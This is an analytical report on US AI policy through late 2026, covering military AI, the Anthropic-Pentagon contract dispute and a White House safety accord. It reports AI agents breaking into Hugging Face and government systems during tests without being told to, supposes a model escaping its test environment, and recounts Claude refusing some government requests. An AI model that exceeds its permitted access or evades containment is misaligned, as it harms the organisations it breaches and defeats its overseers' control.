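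China comes closer to a direct test of whether regulation slows AI developers. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, which undermines the claim that unregulated Chinese rivals are racing ahead. Most leading Chinese models passed the official checks within weeks once the paperwork was standardised, but regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. If leads last only months, as Abiri argues, that delay is serious, and badly designed rules do more harm than they would if leads lasted longer.

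He acknowledges that some rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The Action Plan concedes that missing rules can also slow adoption. For fields such as healthcare, it lists distrust of AI and a "lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes, along with complicated regulation. It also proposes its own sandboxes. Both sides therefore accept that some rules help, and the companies' claim holds only for particular rules whose delays someone has measured.

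#### Whether deregulation improves security

Abiri considers the third premise over three periods. In the near term, he worries about cheap disinformation, such as the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. Over the next few years, he fears that AI will help more people make biological weapons. In the long term, he fears AGI that nobody can control. In each case, he says, deregulation removes tools that would reduce the danger, including labels for synthetic media, screening of DNA orders and tests before release.

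His case is strongest on biology. The harm could be enormous, the checks cost little compared with training a model, and the Action Plan partly supports his view by making DNA screening compulsory. His case is weaker on disinformation, because an American labelling law doesn't bind a foreign intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. On AGI he relies partly on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that can show how a race might go wrong but isn't evidence that one will.

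Abiri's first and third arguments are also in tension. If abilities spread from country to country within months, American rules alone can't keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long, because a Chinese developer might soon release a model with the same ability. Abiri sees this and calls for international coordination, but that makes the security benefit of domestic rules depend on an agreement that does not yet exist. A country acting alone can still get protection against its own developers' mistakes and some time to prepare. Those benefits justify a month of testing, but they may not justify a rule that slows all development and that no rival copies.

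### What the government carried out by late 2026

On the day the plan was published, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, to set up an American AI exports programme within 90 days, and to prevent what he called "woke AI" in government purchases. The Genesis Mission of November 2025, which trains AI on government data for use in research, acted on the plan's chapters on science. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supported the plan, warned that a future administration could easily undo such measures, and he wanted Congress to act.

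#### The fight over state laws

Congress had already rejected a ban on state AI regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed it, according to the ACLU's statement in Iyer. The campaign group Demand Progress therefore called the Action Plan's funding pressure a "zombie" version of the ban.

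Despite the pressure, California, the largest state by population, passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans. That December Trump signed another executive order, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can direct lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants, but it can't cancel a state law by itself. In June 2026 federal officials were still looking for a national approach, and in the autumn the White House turned to a voluntary accord with the largest companies.

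So far, companies have not gotten the single national standard that Google had asked for, and states that want to regulate AI face the threat of litigation and lost grants.

#### The testing centre and open models

CAISI began with China, publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. It found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security and repeated Chinese government narratives more often. The evaluation carried out two of the plan's actions, but it was also the easier half of the centre's job, since no American company objects when the government criticises a Chinese competitor. A published warning about a leading American model would be much better evidence of independence, but the plan gave CAISI no legal power to demand the access it would need to produce one.

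America's AI Action Plan aimed to make American open models a global standard, partly for their "geostrategic value". Withers of CNAS thought at the time that Chinese open models were ahead in both ability and use. The plan's aim had not been met by November 2026, when Chinese open-weight models were in use across American business and two House committees were still asking the government to build an American alternative.

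## The Pentagon's AI strategy of 2026 and human control of weapons

America's AI Action Plan advised the armed forces to hand tasks to AI wherever they could. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned that advice into orders with deadlines in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department issued two related memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

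### Orders for an "AI-first" force

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" fighting force, by which he means that staff should rebuild each process the way they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time. He calls military AI a race, and in one passage an "AI arms race", though he names no rival in the public text. He promises "substantial resources" for computing and points to money that Congress had already provided, but the public text includes no total cost.

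Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to set the speed for everyone else.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
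| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence that relies on changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so Agent Network comes closest to decisions about life and death.

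Each project has a single leader, who had six months to show its intended users a first version. Every service, command and agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to speed up the same way. Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

He also listed internal "blockers", including limits on data sharing, security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that denies data to the department's AI chief has seven days to justify the refusal.

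The waiver power matters because the department's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, not a statute. The public text of the strategy mentions neither that directive nor human judgment. A general power to remove bureaucratic obstacles may not extend to a weapons policy with its own approval process. But the directive relies heavily on testing and senior review, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the obstacles.

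### Slowness and "imperfect alignment"

The strategy's most disputed sentence tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

Hegseth's judgement that delay is a greater risk than misalignment is reasonable for some of the projects. A mechanic who gets a poor summary of a repair manual from GenAI.mil can check the manual, and making three million people wait a year for a more reliable assistant also has drawbacks. But in Agent Network, a misaligned system could help send a missile to the wrong building. Hegseth ranks the two risks the same way in both cases and offers no evidence about the size of either.

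His performance measures also favour speed. Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, how long each improvement cycle takes, how much people use the systems and what effect they have on missions. The public text does not require them to count errors. The 30-day target for new models leaves testers little time, and a model that passes tests for office work may behave quite differently when an operator gives it confusing battlefield data.

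A defender of the strategy could answer that soldiers also die when the enemy's systems are faster. The 2021 commission made a similar argument about defence against drone swarms and missiles. This argument is a good reason to accept some risk in a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where a person may have seconds to react, but a much weaker one for accepting the same risk in planning a strike that could wait until the next morning.

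### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, the people who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy air-defence radars within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. She has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, and she has read the test results. The drones then find and hit the radars on their own. If the department considers that enough human judgment for the situation, the mission complies with the directive, even though nobody would check whether a drone had mistaken a civilian weather radar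 inside the square for a military one.

CNAS (2023) noted that this phrase had been central to the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. The 2021 commission had defended the phrase's flexibility, but that flexibility also means critics can't point to a minimum standard that officials have breached.

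The directive also leaves out cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It probably does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer unless the software is part of a weapon, so it may not apply to much of Agent Network. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

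#### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without telling the public. In the new text, it expects to move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. This change is usually described as moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war might require "completely autonomous systems".

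The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the doctrine can both be true, because the reply describes current practice while the doctrine describes the future. The doctrine also states that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them.

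The department is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The department plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. It will discuss the command's powers with Congress, but the planners say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no law.

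The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Unmanned systems are not always autonomous, since a pilot may steer a drone from miles away. However, assigning a pilot to each drone becomes impractical when there are thousands, so if the command succeeds, it will have a strong reason to let the drones do more on their own.

### The end of the 2024 prohibitions

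President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, came with a governance framework that banned agencies from using AI in certain ways. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They also could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

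On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that appears to cover the framework and its list. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by calling the old memorandum outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates".

NSPM-11 has no comparable list in its public text, though it orders a classified annex. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance and holds commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which it defines as open to monitoring and correction. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears only where the memorandum criticizes America's competitors for neglecting such oversight.

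Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the weapons directive. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. It is not clear whether Hegseth met the deadline.

| Document | What it requires of people | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | 2023 text is the latest known public version; update overdue or unpublished |
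| NSM-25 and its framework, October 2024 | Bans on certain uses; human oversight of others | Rescinded |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Nothing on human judgment in the public text | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Commanders stay accountable; systems must be controllable | In force |

Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 made US AI policy more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats it, along with an executive order on AI security from the same week, as a sign that the administration had become more careful. NSPM-11's several detailed orders on testing and security give Klare's view some support, but on the use of force and surveillance, Trump replaced specific prohibitions with general duties. EPIC's *White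 House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the passages on civil liberties as "lip service".

### Nuclear weapons

The United States has made firmer promises about human control of nuclear weapons than of conventional ones. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2021 commission had asked for the review to include a similar pledge.

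On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement partly addressed the 2021 commission's doubts about Beijing. A month later, Congress declared in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

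Biden and Xi's Lima statement does not define "control". It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American review also covers the actions that inform that decision. A leader could therefore honour the statement while relying on an AI warning that nobody had time to check. The statement also leaves out autonomous conventional weapons that might threaten nuclear forces, such as underwater drones that follow missile submarines. It does not provide for inspections, and Russia was not a party to it.

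NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. When Trump rescinded the 2024 framework, he apparently also ended its ban on removing people from nuclear decisions. This doesn't show that he wants to automate a launch, and neither the statement with Xi nor the declaration by Congress depended on the framework. But the declaration states a policy and doesn't list tasks that AI must not perform.

### The dispute with Anthropic

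The strategy also changed the department's terms for suppliers. Hegseth wants AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to add the term "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was already resisting this condition.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

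Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes much wider restrictions. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By his account, the terms would deny the military a general tool for managing battles, whereas a ban on letting the model choose targets unsupervised would rule out only something the Pentagon says it does not do.

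#### Two designations, two rulings

Talks collapsed in the winter, and in February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March the department sent two notices designating the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. The two notices relied on different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

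| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

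In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had acted to make a public example of Anthropic, violating the company's right to free speech. The appeals court in Washington rejected a similar claim about the second designation. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms, not for its views on AI safety, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

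Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on what Anthropic did, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" further than Congress intended.

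The evidence of danger was mixed. Claude had refused some government requests, including work on threat assessments and on intercepted material that described violence. But Anthropic later fixed these problems, and the government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On that reasoning, most AI model suppliers could pose the same risk if they kept limits the department disliked.

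When Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, it argued that the court had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The company also says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported a rehearing. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports the argument that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, so even in this dispute people used competition to defend restraint. A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

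The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November. Two days later Michael repeated that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. The Pentagon had used the company's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

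The full appeals court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

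#### Who should decide lawful use

The department's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary with the Senate's consent, and commanders answer to both, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Missile makers do not decide which lawful strikes the air force may carry out, and the department sees no reason to give a software company that power. It also argues that commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work. NSPM-11 makes this general policy by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system they depend on without government approval.

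The strongest reply is that "lawful" permits too much when the law is older than the technology. American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without the warrant they would need to demand such records from a phone company. Analysts who had to read the records themselves could follow only a few people, but an AI system could build a profile of everyone in the data, and the agency might need no new legal authority.

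The law of war restricts whom armed forces may attack and how, but no general American statute requires a person to approve each strike. The closest rule is the weapons directive, which Hegseth can rewrite. Trump rescinded the 2024 prohibitions, which shows how easily an administration can remove limits set by executive policy. A supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" would have no contractual ground to object to whatever replaced those limits. Anthropic also argues that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement.

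The department has the stronger argument about who should make the final decision, since a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for public law. But that argument does not justify the blacklisting, because the Pentagon could have kept its authority by buying from a supplier that accepted its terms, while leaving contractors free to use Claude for other tasks. The critics' case also has a weakness, because Anthropic's limits apply only to its own models. If Congress legislated limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, they would bind the department whichever model it used.

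## The White House accord and task force of autumn 2026

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were at odds over limits on how officials could use the company's models, AI developers were struggling to limit what their models did on their own. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites.

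Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations, so a rule against misuse by customers would not have helped. The government needed a way to know whether the developers had their models under control.

### Calls to slow down

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress. He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate the pace of development, and he wanted governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

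A company can let evaluators in on its own, but if it slows down alone, it may lose customers to a rival. It needs its competitors to slow down too, and an agreement among them to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A law that set the same limits for every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

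Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a treaty or statute requiring it. But Meta judged the risk by its own standards, and nothing obliges a competitor with a similar model to do the same. Delaying one release also doesn't slow development if the engineers keep working on the next model.

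Trump had already ordered officials in June to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would work. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules were private.

### What the companies signed

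On 29 September, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord to breaches by AI agents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

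The companies promised four layers of control:

1. They will monitor what their models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, especially in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats. They will also try to prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and see that the company fixes any problems.
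3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company will make its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an outside auditor finds in March that a model sometimes escapes from its test environment. The auditor tells the board committee, which asks the engineers for a fix. In April the directors decide the fix is good enough and release the model, though the auditor disagrees. The company has arguably kept its promise, because the four layers don't require it to publish the audit, tell the government or wait until the auditor is satisfied.

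The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards, so they will help decide what counts as passing their own audits. Companies also pay the accountants who check their books, but they don't write the accounting rules. California may fill part of this gap, since it has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's analysis.

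#### How much the promise is worth

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing. The accord adds no legal duties, but the companies accepted that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step".

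President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Many developers already have internal safety teams, so the outside auditor and the board committee are the bigger additions. These measures could do some good even without a law. Directors who receive a written warning find it harder to claim later that they didn't know, and employees can point to a public promise when a manager wants to skip a test.

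The accord sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. It includes a form of Amodei's outside evaluation but not his coordinated pacing. It also covers only six companies, excluding Microsoft and Amazon. The signatories wrote of every company "training and deploying" frontier models, a much larger group than those who signed.

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. He gave them 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. If Congress adopted one, it could change which systems existing AI laws cover. Safety researchers already use the term much more narrowly, for a future system that outthinks everyone. An official who promises to control "super intelligence" could now mean either such a system or a program that sorts tax queries.

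### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

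The members include Vice President Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, a co-author of the 2025 Action Plan, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists no participants from civil liberties or AI safety groups, though Trump promised to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

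#### A charter that asks about too little and too much regulation

Trump's announcement did not specify the force's timetable or powers, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Press accounts of the charter say the force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times reports that the charter also covers whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

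Asking about both dangers is sensible, since a bad rule can delay useful products without making anyone safer. But officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that industry would remain the main manager of risk, and the charter directs the task force to look for ways to improve the federal response under existing legal authority. Clayton and his colleagues can still conclude that Congress should pass a law, but they start by assuming that companies will manage most of the risk.

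The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or on 12 February if counted from the first meeting on 15 October. The White House may extend the task force's term or hand its functions to an agency.

#### The first meeting

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the force divided its work at the October meeting.

| Workstream | Leader | Task |
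|---|---|---|
| Risk study | David Sacks, through the president's council of science advisers | Assess risks in cyber security, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other problems |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Protect essential services |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Coordinate the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies |
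| The accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | Help put the companies' promises into practice |

The accord therefore now has officials assigned to it, which it lacked when the companies signed. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing. But according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House account of the meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

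Michael's committee has a difficult task if reporting stays voluntary. He keeps calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic would be reporting its security failures to a system he designed. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies for the same failures. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a laboratory to report as little as possible. A legal duty to report, with some protection for companies that report promptly, would give laboratories a stronger reason to be candid.

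There was no public sign of interim findings by early December. The Justice Department created a related task force through a memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, this task force is meant to coordinate AI investigations, protect American technology from foreign misuse and advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. That could prevent duplicated work, but it could also slow cases and give companies another office to lobby.

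### Leading "responsibly"

"We have to lead and lead responsibly," Clayton said after the first meeting. He named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors along with China, according to Asianet Newsable. He had earlier told the *Wall Street Journal* why he put leadership first: "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries."

This argument is persuasive for an enemy's cyberattack, because defenders with better AI may find the weak point first, but much less so for agents that leave their test environment. The companies behind the breaches of summer 2026 were among the world's leading AI companies, and whoever builds the most capable agents may be the first to discover how they fail.

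Kupor made a different argument in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said there is "no magical kill switch", so adversaries would keep going if the United States slowed down. That is a real problem for an American slowdown, but it is not a reason to avoid inspecting American companies. Kupor himself wants some inspection. He said the government would not simply take the companies' word that their safety work was done, and he raised the possibility of officials checking audit results and taking enforcement action.

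Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, and said the people in the laboratories had to accept responsibility (The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

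Clayton expects government and industry to develop controls together, and cites the risk models that financial regulators developed with banks and investment firms. Following that example would mean more regulation than he may intend, because the SEC and the Federal Reserve can also demand records from the firms they supervise and punish those that break the rules. The Super Intelligence Force has no comparable power over laboratories.

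House Democrats made a similar point. Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would bring concrete protections or only good publicity. Some companies also want binding rules. In June, OpenAI published a federal blueprint that proposed "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan. A year earlier, OpenAI had proposed voluntary cooperation with Washington as an alternative to state rules.

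Advocacy groups have called for stronger oversight. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for compulsory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, wants Congress to question technology executives at hearings. The administration is studying compulsory incident reporting, so some agreement on it is possible, but a power to halt deployment is much harder to reconcile with a policy of staying first in AI.

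### The dialogue with China

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

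The two governments described the arrangement differently. Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that both leaders had agreed to the new term. China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a Xinhua story, had described the Manhattan talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The name may not matter much for a hotline, but it would matter in an agreement to restrict "super intelligence" if one side meant all AI and the other meant only systems beyond human ability.

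#### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent outlined plans to exchange information on testing models before release, keep AI under human control and report serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Bessent planned to discuss these subjects with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen the following week. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) noted that their earlier talks had produced little of substance.

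Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, although Fox News reported that he had also said both leaders wanted regulations. Bessent spoke to Chinese officials during the trip, but neither government appears to have announced the result of a formal session on AI or a start date for the incident channel.

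The most specific news came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports all three versions.

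The two versions differ in what they allow. Requiring people to take part in every military decision would prohibit a drone from picking out a lorry and destroying it by itself. If people need only be involved in launching a major operation, a general can order an offensive and thousands of drones can then choose their own targets for hours. This looser version would also fit the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, in which AI starts actions while a person monitors them, so the United States might not have to change anything.

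Even so, the agreement is broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Its value depends on whether Beijing understood it in the same way. Xi's remarks, as Xinhua reported them, were about keeping AI in general under human control and did not mention military operations. Bessent did not describe a joint text or any means of verification.

#### Talking about safety while tightening chip controls

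Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, a rule Bessent had pushed for. He said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because they were "our shield" against hostile AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)).

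The safety talks have probably been easier to hold because they exclude chips. The two countries could share a warning about an escaped agent while disagreeing completely about exports. But an agreement to limit AI development would probably depend on inspecting chips and data centres, and each new export restriction gives Beijing another reason to distrust such a proposal. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggests that the governments may begin with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

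### Congress after the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and an exit poll suggested that AI had mattered to many voters. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents from the administration and AI companies. They have promised to investigate AI companies, government surveillance and chip exports.

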